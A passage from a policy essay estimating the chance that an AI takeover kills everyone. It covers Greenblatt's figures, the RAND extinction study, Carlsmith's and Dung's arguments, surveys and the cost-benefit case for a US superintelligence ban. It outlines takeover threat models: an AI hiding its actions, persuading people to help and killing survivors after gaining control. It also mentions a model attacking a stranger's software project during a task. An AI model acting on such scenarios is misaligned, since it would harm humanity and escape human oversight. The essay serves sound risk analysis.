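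Evidence from existing models doesn't settle this. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), one of the main disagreements between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind was how much it matters that current AIs are mostly pretty nice. Claude Mythos 5's attack on a stranger's software project suggests that a model can put its task ahead of its concern for others. But the attack helped with the task, and the cost argument requires a model to act on that concern only when doing so barely interferes with its goals.

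### Whether people would be worth keeping

An AI that didn't care about us might still keep us alive if we were useful, though its reasons for doing so would probably be temporary. During a takeover, it would need people to run power stations and repair machines until robots could replace them. Greenblatt adds that killing fewer people could help an AI keep its human allies during the transition.

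Salib and Goldstein use the theory of comparative advantage to explain why even an AI that is better than us at everything could gain by hiring people. But the theory doesn't guarantee that anyone can live on what they earn. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Horses could still pull carts, but their work was no longer worth the cost of feed and land. Soares thinks an AI would turn the matter in our bodies into a better trading partner once it could.

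Horses also show that animals can survive after people stop keeping them for their usefulness. The United States has more than 6 million horses today, largely because people enjoy them. Soares uses these surviving horses to argue that our survival would depend on an AI liking us, and liking us more than whatever it could replace us with.

An AI might find it convenient to respect human property. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan 2026), Assadi, chief of staff at the AI company Mechanize, discusses whether AIs with property rights would respect ours. He and Filan consider the British settlement of Tasmania. After settlers arrived in 1803, war and disease reduced the Aboriginal population from several thousand to a few hundred in about thirty years. The settlers had strong property rights among themselves, but they wanted the land more than they wanted to trade for it.

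The colonization of Tasmania fits the fear of expropriation well, and it also shows that conquest can nearly destroy a people without an order to kill them all. Aboriginal Tasmanians survived, and their descendants live there today. But the settlers had no reason to make the island uninhabitable, because they needed the same climate and clean water, and machines might have such a reason.

Greenblatt takes seriously the stranger possibility that someone else might give an AI something in return for keeping us alive. This could be an alien civilization that the AI meets later, or a distant one that it never meets. The second case would be what philosophers call acausal trade, where each side does what the other would want because it predicts that the other will do the same. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store our brain states and sell them to aliens, but he rightly doubts that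 people have this in mind when they ask why AI wouldn't leave us alone. We can also test very little of an argument that depends on what aliens would do.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Weighing these considerations, Greenblatt guessed that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill, on average, about half of the people then alive, and that the chance of literal extinction was about 25%. He assumed that the AIs had seized effectively all power, that no group of people controlled them, and that they hadn't earned the power through honest deals. He described his notes as low-effort and very speculative.

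His estimate for industrial expansion starts with an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least slight motivation to keep people alive, from their own preferences or from trade. He put the chance that slight motivation would not be enough at 20%. The chance that it exists and suffices is therefore

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68,

or about 70%. He then allowed for AIs that care a good deal more than slightly, and for AIs that don't want rapid growth. This left about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people.

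| Cause of death | Chance that a large fraction of people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| AIs that actively want people dead, or want to do something equivalent to them | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | No separate figure; about 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The last column adds up to 24%, which he rounded to 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases he expected about 35% of people to die on average, which adds roughly another 25 percentage points, for a total of about half. This average combines cases in which everyone dies with cases in which hardly anyone does, so it doesn't mean that half is the most likely death toll.

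Greenblatt's conclusion depends heavily on the first number. If we replace his 85% with 12%, in line with the skeptical commenter, the chance that slight concern exists and is enough falls from about 70% to about 10%. Industrial expansion would then probably kill most people, and extinction would become much more likely. Nobody can measure that number, so two careful people can follow the same steps and disagree about whether a takeover would probably kill everyone.

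Greenblatt has also revised his figures. In a comment beneath Soares's post, he gave a 50% chance that AIs would kill more than 99% of people after a takeover and, if they did, a two-thirds chance that they would kill everyone, which implies a one-third chance of extinction. He later edited the comment to lower the first figure to about 20%. He treats these figures as impressions to revise as he thinks more. He also doubts that the chance of extinction should change what anyone does, since a takeover would be terrible in any case.

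His 25% differs slightly from the last factor in the three-step formula because it excludes takeovers that people order and assumes that the AIs hold effectively all power. A system that only just meets the capacity test might hold much less power. This would make it more dangerous in one way, because it would have more to fear from people. Greenblatt expects less powerful AIs to kill a larger fraction of people during a takeover. Christiano agrees that weaker systems might kill to carry out a threat, or because they had no other way to be sure of winning. A far stronger system could guard everyone with a trivial share of its resources, so it would have less need to kill us for safety, but its industry could do far more damage to the planet.

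Several people who expect AI to escape human control do not predict extinction. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) expected a permanent loss of control if anyone builds superintelligence without more robust alignment, and said that "most people could die" as a result. Kokotajlo, in a discussion with Erdil, said he expects misaligned AIs to be in charge unless companies slow down substantially, but does not think it likely that everyone will be dead. He was correcting the host, who had introduced him as believing that AI would probably kill us all within a few years.

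### Survival under AI rule

Asking only whether people would live or die leaves out many possible results of a takeover. Christiano listed several in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, quoted his warning that within a year misaligned AI might leave members of the audience "dead or enslaved", or disrupt their lives through collateral damage. According to Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, he also said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of the audience. He did not predict in either remark that nobody would survive.

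Some imagined outcomes are hard to classify. Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI changes their brains without informed consent so much that they become extremely different people, but not if they agree to let an AI copy their minds into computers. He counts extinction only if the takeover causes it within 300 years.

| After the takeover | Is every human dead in the ordinary sense? | How Greenblatt's definitions classify it |
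|---|---|---|
| People live on much of the Earth but decide nothing important | No | Survival |
| Machines ruin the surface and keep a few thousand people in shelters | No | Nearly everyone dies, but humanity isn't extinct |
| The AI copies everyone's mind into computers with their consent, and their bodies die | That depends on whether a copied mind is a living human | Survival |
| The AI rewires everyone's brain so that they adore it | No | Extinction |
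| Everyone lives out a normal life, but the AI prevents all births | Yes, after about a century | Extinction |

People in the shelters would be alive because an AI had some slight reason to keep them alive, and that reason might not extend to keeping them comfortable. The imagined AI that would never give us a star, for example, would use many resources to avoid killing people but none to give them a future. Slight concern therefore makes it more likely that people would survive, but not much more likely that the survivors would have good lives.

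The rewired people would still be alive and physically healthy, so this outcome would not be extinction if the word meant the death of every human being. Greenblatt's wider definition, which includes such outcomes, seems better for deciding what we should want to avoid. But it makes his 25% higher than an estimate of biological extinction would be, though probably only slightly, since he thinks such outcomes are unlikely.

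A takeover is also less likely to end in extinction if a person directs the AI than if the AI pursues its own goals. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries less about AI wiping out humanity than about some people using it "to oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans". A dictator with obedient machines wouldn't need his subjects' labor and could kill enormous numbers of them. But he would still need air and food, and he would probably want at least his family and friends to live. The exception is a person who wants the world to end, as the leaders of Aum Shinrikyo apparently did.

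### Whether an AI could kill everyone

Motive aside, killing every human would be hard. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) points out that a catastrophe would have to reach people across a very wide range of environments and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. People would also have to fail to understand and respond to the threat in time.

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, the lead author, described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). He and his two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove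 it. They ignored whether an AI would want to kill everyone and asked only whether it could, using nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate climate change. They didn't count the collapse of civilization as extinction.

They concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. People are too numerous and spread out, and the explosions and the nuclear winter that followed would probably not ruin all farmland.

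The RAND team could not rule out extinction by engineered disease. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team thought an attack could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. The main obstacle to extinction would be communities that isolated themselves, which an AI would have to find and kill by other means. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) also reports that RAND thinks an attacker would need to follow up in some way to reach isolated groups.

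RAND also couldn't rule out extinction through deliberate climate change. Warming from carbon dioxide would leave some places habitable, perhaps near the poles, but a determined effort to release much stronger greenhouse gases could leave none. According to The Sociable, RAND considered this a true extinction threat, although it was unclear what AI would add.

An AI would need four things to succeed by any of these routes, the team found:

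- an objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep going without people to support it.

Vermeer called all the scenarios immensely challenging and said none could happen by accident. He also thought somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

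RAND could not rule out two of its three scenarios, which counts against its hypothesis. But the findings are reassuring about an AI that has to act while people still govern themselves, because governments could notice unusual factories, close borders and shut down data centers. The study is much less informative about the deaths that Soares and Greenblatt fear most. Heat from expanding industry could kill everyone even if the AI had no objective of causing extinction, and RAND didn't include that scenario. So Vermeer's first requirement applies to deliberate killing, and an AI would mostly need the abilities in the other three for a takeover anyway.

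### Whether the means matter after a takeover

The Existential Risk Observatory (2025), in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, objected that RAND had tested the wrong thing. An AI wouldn't have to kill everyone to take control, any more than human conquerors do. Once it had complete control, it could cause extinction by any means and take as long as it liked.

The Observatory gives the example of the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and was followed by the country's surrender. The ratio is a little misleading, because Germany had already invaded with an army the Dutch could not hold off for long, and fighting elsewhere in the country had killed more people. The Netherlands also regained its freedom in 1945 because other countries were still fighting, and an AI that wanted to disempower humanity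 would have to defeat those countries too. Still, the Observatory is right that conquest usually takes far fewer deaths than extermination.

The occupation that followed is stronger evidence for the second half of the argument. About 140,000 Jews lived in the Netherlands under German rule. Because the occupiers already controlled the country, they were able to deport and murder roughly 100,000 of them, with the help of Dutch records, officials and police. More than a quarter still survived, many because other people hid them. An AI that controlled every government might find most people easily and still struggle to find the last few thousand, at least for some years.

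A commenter on the reply complained that the Observatory had changed the question and should have described a concrete strategy. The complaint is fair with regard to RAND's question, which was about methods of extinction, but it is less convincing as an argument that humans would survive. If nobody could resist or escape, an AI wouldn't need an especially ingenious method. It could make part of the population kill the rest, as the Observatory suggested in a reply, or just stop food from reaching people.

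An AI with enough time could bring humanity close to extinction without killing anyone, by allowing only one child per couple. Each generation would then be roughly half the size of the one before. If it were exactly half, eight billion people would become fewer than 4,000 after 21 generations. At 30 years per generation, that would take about 630 years, which is longer than Greenblatt's 300-year limit.

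An AI would need more capacity to kill everyone before taking control than to take control, but much less to kill everyone afterward. A system that could at first only disempower humanity might therefore gain the ability to destroy it by ruling. The chance that everyone dies after a successful takeover then depends more on the AI's goals than on its weapons.

But taking control would not enable an AI to operate without people, the last of RAND's four requirements. An AI that still depended on human miners and engineers would have to keep many of them alive until machines could do their jobs. That might take years, and in the meantime some of them would be working inside its power stations, where they might be able to cut off its electricity.

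## How likely extinction is, and how likely it must be to justify a ban

Suppose somebody builds a system that could disempower humanity. Say there is a 30% chance that it tries, a 50% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 40% chance that a successful takeover kills everyone. With these invented numbers, the three-step formula gives

P(takeover) = 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15

P(extinction by takeover) = 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06.

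The 15% chance of a takeover consists of a 6% chance that everyone dies and a 9% chance that at least some people survive but are disempowered. Other routes to extinction, such as a failed takeover attempt that starts a nuclear war, would add to the 6%.

Each of the three probabilities is worrying, but together they make extinction by takeover unlikely. Someone who thinks even one step is unlikely should also think extinction by takeover is unlikely, because it requires all three. If the steps are equally likely, each needs a probability of about 80% to make this outcome more likely than not.

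Halving any of the numbers halves the chance of extinction, so the steps that people disagree about most make the most difference to the estimate. This table changes one number at a time, using low and high values that somebody could seriously defend.

| Step | Chance of extinction with a low value | Chance of extinction with a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt (30% in the example) | 0.6%, if the chance of an attempt is 3% | 18%, if it is 90% |
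| Success (50%) | 1.2%, if the chance of success is 10% | 11%, if it is 95% |
| Everyone dies (40%) | 0.75%, if the chance of this is 5% | 14%, if it is 95% |

The chance of an attempt has the widest range and the least direct evidence, because nobody has observed whether a system capable of disempowering humanity would try to. On a strict reading of the capacity test, a system qualifies only if an attempt would succeed, so the chance of success is close to 100%. Using that figure doubles the original results to 30% for takeover and 12% for extinction. Greenblatt's estimate that a takeover by misaligned AI has a 25% chance of causing extinction would instead lower the original extinction result from 6% to just under 4%.

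Moderate differences in the probability of each step can also produce a large difference in the chance of extinction. Multiplying probabilities of 20%, 40% and 30% gives a 2.4% chance, while multiplying 50%, 70% and 60% gives 21%.

### Carlsmith's and Dung's arguments

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gave his own probability for each of the six premises in his argument, which covers the period up to 2070. Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

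| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI agents that make plans, understand how power works and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Agents that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than agents that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
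| Some deployed agents seek power in ways that have a huge impact, such as more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| Their power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

Carlsmith called this 5% highly unstable, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

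Neither figure is an estimate of the chance of extinction. Getting one would require replacing the 95% with the chance that everyone dies. Using Greenblatt's 25% would reduce the original result to about 1.4%.

The 5% also accounts for the possibility that nobody can build such agents by 2070 or has much reason to. If we assume that the first two premises are true, the other four give about 10%. Carlsmith's figure for systems that meet the capacity test would presumably be higher still, because the 40% in his fifth premise allows for the possibility that the agents may be too weak to disempower humanity.

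Leonard Dung's argument is shorter and has a bolder conclusion, that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. It has four main premises:

1. By 2100, people will be able to build AI that is capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. If they can build it, somebody will, because the incentives are strong and it is hard for rivals to agree to hold back.
3. If somebody builds such AI, somebody will build a misaligned version, because alignment is difficult and many developers may try.
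4. Some misaligned version will try to disempower humanity, because that would help with a wide range of goals.

Dung doesn't need to estimate the chance of success, because he uses "capable" in the strict sense, meaning that the AI would succeed if it tried. But this makes the first premise harder to establish, since an AI that would only probably succeed doesn't count as capable.

Dung counts extinction as one form of disempowerment and thinks it the most likely one, but his conclusion doesn't depend on that. He leaves it to readers to decide how likely each premise is. If each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion is at least 41% likely. If each has a 50% chance, it is at least 6% likely. These are minimums because humanity could also lose power in other ways, such as gradually.

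Thorstad's and Gallow's objections to instrumental convergence apply to the fourth premise. A ban is meant to make the second premise false, so a supporter of the bill can't treat that premise as certain. If competition guarantees that somebody will build the system, a ban will fail.

### Whether long arguments understate the risk

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles that Donald Trump would have to clear to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump about an even chance at each, which made the chance of clearing all six about 2%. Trump won the nomination the following year. Yudkowsky later used this as an example of what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone splits an event into many steps, gives each a reasonable-sounding probability, and ends up with a tiny probability for the whole event. One surprising result doesn't prove that 2%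 was wrong, but Silver later conceded that he had underestimated Trump.

The mistake is usually a failure to update after each step. Suppose there are two equally likely possibilities. Either AI is easy to keep safe, and each of the three steps to extinction has a 10% chance, or it is very hard, and each has a 90% chance. Averaged over the two, every step has a 50% chance, so a careless forecaster multiplies 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 and gets 12.5%. But the true figure is

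(0.1³ + 0.9³) / 2 = 0.365,

or nearly three times as much. If a system does attempt a takeover, that is strong evidence that AI is hard to keep safe, so the chance of success given an attempt is 82%, not 50%. After a successful takeover, the chance that everyone dies is 89%. Multiplying 0.5 by these gives 36.5% again.

Carlsmith's method is therefore sound if his later probabilities take the earlier premises into account, but this is difficult to do. To estimate the fifth premise, he has to imagine a world where alignment has turned out to be hard and AI agents have already done a trillion dollars' worth of damage, and then judge how people would cope. He could easily picture today's world by mistake. Taking the earlier premises into account doesn't always raise the estimate, because a disaster that large might frighten governments into acting, which would make the later steps less likely.

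Pessimists can make the same error in the other direction. Someone could list six things that must go right for humanity to stay in control, give each an 80% chance, and conclude that the overall chance is only 26%. That figure is too low if success at one makes success at the next more likely, as it probably would. Carlsmith's use of six premises doesn't by itself show that his estimate is too low. A good check is to compare the product of the probabilities with a direct guess about the outcome and, if they are far apart, work out which one to change.

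### What surveys and forecasters have found

The best-known survey of AI researchers dates from the fall of 2023, when the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that respondents gave a median probability of 5% that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high answers.

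A different group of respondents estimated the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Their median was 10%, twice the median for the broader question. The higher figure makes little sense as a considered view, because losing control of AI is only one way that advances in AI could lead to extinction. Many respondents were probably giving quick impressions that depended on the wording. Serious concern was still common in the field, since between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, put the chance above 10%.

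These questions don't isolate the probability of extinction, because they combine it with disempowerment. A researcher who answered 10% might have meant 9% for disempowerment and 1% for extinction, or the reverse. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but according to its *FAQ*, the results had not been published as of October 2025.

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections and wars) answered a separate question about extinction. They spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade each other, and Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues published the results in 2023. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Extinction here included any fall in the population to below 5,000. The medians were 12%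 and about 2% for a catastrophe in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Both groups therefore thought humanity would probably survive an AI disaster on that scale.

Superforecasters' records are a reason to take the lower figures seriously, but they earned those records mostly on questions about the next year or two. They also underestimated the speed of AI progress. The median superforecaster in the tournament expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. This error doesn't show that their extinction forecasts are wrong, but people who expected slow progress had less reason to expect dangerous AI this century.

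Newer figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey of experts, superforecasters and the public in May and June 2026. It asked about catastrophes in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert gives a 2% chance of AI causing one by 2100 if AI progresses slowly, and a 10% chance if AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

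This question is unusually close to the question of what would happen if somebody built superintelligence, at least if superintelligence is defined by performance. But a catastrophe that kills 10% of people leaves about seven billion alive. The question also excludes takeovers that kill hardly anyone and includes disasters in which people use AI as a weapon. Experts thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage.

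People who choose to work on AI risk, or to attend events about it, give much higher figures. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. One of them put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard, asked a version of the AI Impacts question before the event began, gave a mean estimate of 50.5%. People who expect catastrophe are more likely to attend such events, so these results are weak evidence of what researchers in general believe.

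Hubinger's September estimate, reported in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, was one of the few to concern extinction alone. He put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. The experts' median estimate for a much smaller catastrophe by 2050 was only 5%, even assuming rapid AI progress. Hubinger knows far more than most people about how the leading models behave, but that doesn't tell him how governments would respond to an attempted takeover, or whether an AI that won would leave people alive.

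*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes two still higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, without giving a time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. That condition makes Williams's figure especially relevant to a ban, but we would also need his estimate with a ban in place to see how much he thinks it would reduce the risk.

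Other prominent estimates are even harder to compare, because their wording could also describe a disaster that most people survive. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 10–25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Bengio has given a 20% chance of a catastrophic outcome.

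*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question about future AI advances. Their answers add almost no independent evidence, because the models learned from text that discusses the same surveys and arguments.

| Who answered | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment caused by AI, no time limit | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
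| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| People at a summit on existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Experts, May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people by 2100 | Median 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid progress |
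| Hubinger, September 2026 | Extinction caused by AI within ten years | Above 10% |
| 241 language models, 2026 | Same as the AI researchers | About 10% |

None of these people estimated the chance of extinction if somebody builds a system that could disempower humanity. That chance should be higher than their overall estimates of extinction by AI, at least if they think such a system would be the main cause. For example, an expert might give a 3% chance of extinction by 2100, all of it from such systems, and a 50% chance that somebody builds one by then. Those estimates imply a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 if somebody does build one.

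### The case for banning a capacity

The bill's sponsors don't rely on any particular probability. They argue that some abilities are too dangerous for anyone to create, whatever the system's goals or its developer's intentions. Roll Call reported that Sanders told reporters it is irresponsible to let industry leaders make their products more advanced if they acknowledge they are losing control.

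They also argue that the companies have already accepted that they should stop developing AI they can't make safe. The September 3 press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office quotes promises by Meta and OpenAI to do this, and a similar promise by Anthropic in 2023 to pause or delay. According to the release, none of them has taken meaningful steps to back up these promises. That is a little unfair to OpenAI, which put its largest planned training run on hold after the July hack. But without a law, each company decides for itself whether its safeguards are good enough, and it loses money if it decides they aren't.

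A person who breaks the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves it or ends its right to do business. Sanders and Casar describe the prison term in their summary as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, though the federal minimum for making an atomic weapon without authorization is higher, at 25 years.

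The nuclear comparison supports the sponsors on one important point. Prosecutors don't have to prove that someone with a homemade atomic bomb planned to use it, or that it would probably have gone off, because Congress bans private bombs outright, given how much harm they could do. But inspectors can identify the material for a bomb much more easily than they could identify a superintelligence. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb. Power stations mostly use uranium enriched far too little for a bomb, so a government can license reactors and still forbid weapons. Developers don't know of any similar line between an AI that can do a scientist's job and an AI that can overthrow governments.

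Smallpox may be a better comparison. Since 2004, possessing the live virus without authorization has been a federal crime with a minimum sentence of 25 years. Like a superintelligence, the virus could spread beyond its owner's control, and the law applies even to someone who keeps it in a locked freezer. But smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, so its danger is known from experience. The law also lets the government authorize research on the virus, whereas the bill would have the new department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

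Ordinary criminal law also punishes people for creating danger. Under the Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, it is an offense to recklessly put someone in danger of death or serious injury, even if nobody gets hurt. The harm doesn't have to be more likely than not. If a man loads one chamber of a six-shot revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a stranger and pulls the trigger, he commits the offense even though the chance that the gun fires is only about 17%.

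That 17% is close to the 15% chance of a takeover in the worked example. But recklessness means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk, so the reason for taking it matters. A surgeon can justify an operation with a 17% chance of killing the patient if the patient would otherwise die. AI companies see themselves as more like the surgeon, because they hope to cure diseases and end poverty. Unlike the patient, who agrees to the operation, the world's eight billion people have not been asked whether they accept the risk from superintelligence.

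### What critics say a ban would cost

Reason objects that the bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Developers often can't predict what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, so an engineer who trains a general model in 2027 may know there is some chance it will show one of the precursors. A prosecutor could argue that going ahead was reckless, even if the engineer hoped no precursor would appear and tested the model carefully afterward.

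A law that punished only intention would have the opposite problem, since a company could avoid it by never saying that it wanted to build superintelligence. Recklessness is a reasonable standard for a system that could overthrow governments, but much less so for the precursors, some of which existing models may already have. The threat of prison could also discourage safety testing, because a company that finds a precursor learns that it has an illegal system. Congress could reduce this problem by protecting developers who report what they find and shut the system down.

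The other main drawback of a ban is the loss of benefits. In *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin argued that governments should mostly deal with harms as evidence of them appears, because rules based on speculative fears slow down technology that could make people healthier and richer. This is good advice when people can correct their mistakes, as with a program that unfairly refuses loans, but it doesn't work for a mistake that kills everyone. ITIF's point about lost benefits still applies, particularly to the bill's broad performance test, which could ban useful systems that pose no threat to any government.

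In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for making society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defense against AI risks. They expect AI to be transformative, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on AI's capabilities. That would give institutions time to adapt.

Resilience matters to the capacity test because whether a system could disempower humanity depends partly on the defenses it would face. Better cybersecurity, vaccine stockpiles, and weapons that software can't launch would all raise the skill a takeover needs. They would also help against criminals, hostile governments, and AI built in countries that ignore a ban. But nobody knows how to defend against a machine far more capable than the people and AI systems opposing it, and if AI research speeds up, institutions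 may have less time than Kapoor and his colleagues expect. The case for resilience therefore strongly supports adding other defenses to a ban, but gives less support to forgoing the ban altogether.

An American ban would not bind developers in other countries. Roll Call reported that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory pause in the United States without an international agreement. The bill would direct the new department to seek one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* favors a halt but says it would need "global coordination encompassing all relevant companies and governments". An American ban could still delay superintelligence, since several of the leading developers are American, but it could also let a less careful developer take the lead.

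### How high the probability has to be

A ban prevents the good that a system might do as well as the harm. Suppose the ban reduces the chance that anybody builds a system able to disempower humanity by d. Let e be the chance that everyone dies if somebody builds one, L the loss if everyone dies, and B the benefit if they don't. Let F stand for the ban's other costs, such as enforcement and the loss of harmless systems. The ban does more good than harm if

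d × [e × L − (1 − e) × B] > F.

Take the 6% chance of extinction from the worked example, and count only the eight billion people alive today. Suppose that a system that didn't kill everyone would save 100 million lives through better medicine, and that the ban lowers the chance of anybody building it by 10 percentage points. Then

0.1 × [0.06 × 8 billion − 0.94 × 100 million] ≈ 39 million lives.

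In this example, extinction is very unlikely and the ban mostly fails to stop anyone, but it would still be worth having unless its other downsides were as bad as 39 million deaths.

The result is sensitive to the benefits, though. If the system would save 500 million lives, about as many as the world now loses to all causes in eight years, the same calculation gives only 1 million. Ignoring the other costs, the lowest probability of extinction that justifies the ban is

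e = B / (B + L).

The probability of extinction needed to justify a ban is about 1% if the system would save 100 million lives, 6% if it would save 500 million and 20% if it would save two billion. So someone who expects superintelligence to cure nearly every disease can accept the same probability of extinction as the bill's supporters and still reasonably oppose the ban.

The calculation so far counts every outcome without extinction as a success, including the 9% chance that people survive a takeover but lose power. If that outcome is half as bad as extinction, the expected loss from building the system is (0.06 + 0.09 × 0.5) × 8 billion, equivalent to 840 million lives. The system brings benefits only in the 85% of cases without a takeover, so even one that would save 500 million lives has an expected gain of just 425 million. The calculation now clearly favors the ban. A legislator who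 considers disempowerment nearly as bad as extinction mainly needs to know how likely a takeover is, and much less whether it would kill everyone.

Including future generations makes extinction look far worse. With Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million would save ten billion lives on average, more than the number of people alive today. By this reasoning, almost any ban that lowered the risk at all would be justified. But a safe superintelligence might protect those future people, for instance by preventing an engineered pandemic. A ban would then raise the chance of extinction from other causes, and that increase would be multiplied by the same number of lives. The case for a ban therefore depends on whether it lowers the total risk, which is hard to estimate when the differences are so small.

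A ban can even raise the risk of extinction from AI itself. Suppose that without a ban there is a 50% chance that somebody builds the system, and a 6% chance of extinction if they do. The overall risk is 3%. An American ban reduces the chance that anybody builds it to 40%, but the remaining developers are less careful, so the chance of extinction if one of them succeeds is 9%. The overall risk rises to 0.4 × 0.09, or 3.6%, even though the system is less likely to be built. If an international agreement cut the chance of anybody building it to 10%, the risk would fall to 0.9%, even if the developers who broke the agreement were just as careless.

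Congress also has options besides a permanent ban and inaction. The government has already restricted particular models through a June 12, 2026 export-control directive that suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The bill itself includes another option, licensing. Advanced AI would need a charter after the pause, Stan reported, and the department could refuse charters to dangerous systems. The permanent ban therefore has to do better than licensing alone. The ban would help if the department misjudged a system or gave in to pressure from a company or a president, but it would do harm if researchers found a reliable way to make superintelligence safe and the law still forbade it.

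Congress could repeal the ban in that case, though people who might have lived with better medicine would have died in the meantime. Nobody could reverse extinction, or perhaps even disempowerment. This is a good reason to accept some harm from delay while the probabilities are so uncertain, provided the ban actually delays superintelligence and researchers use the time to find out whether it can be safe.
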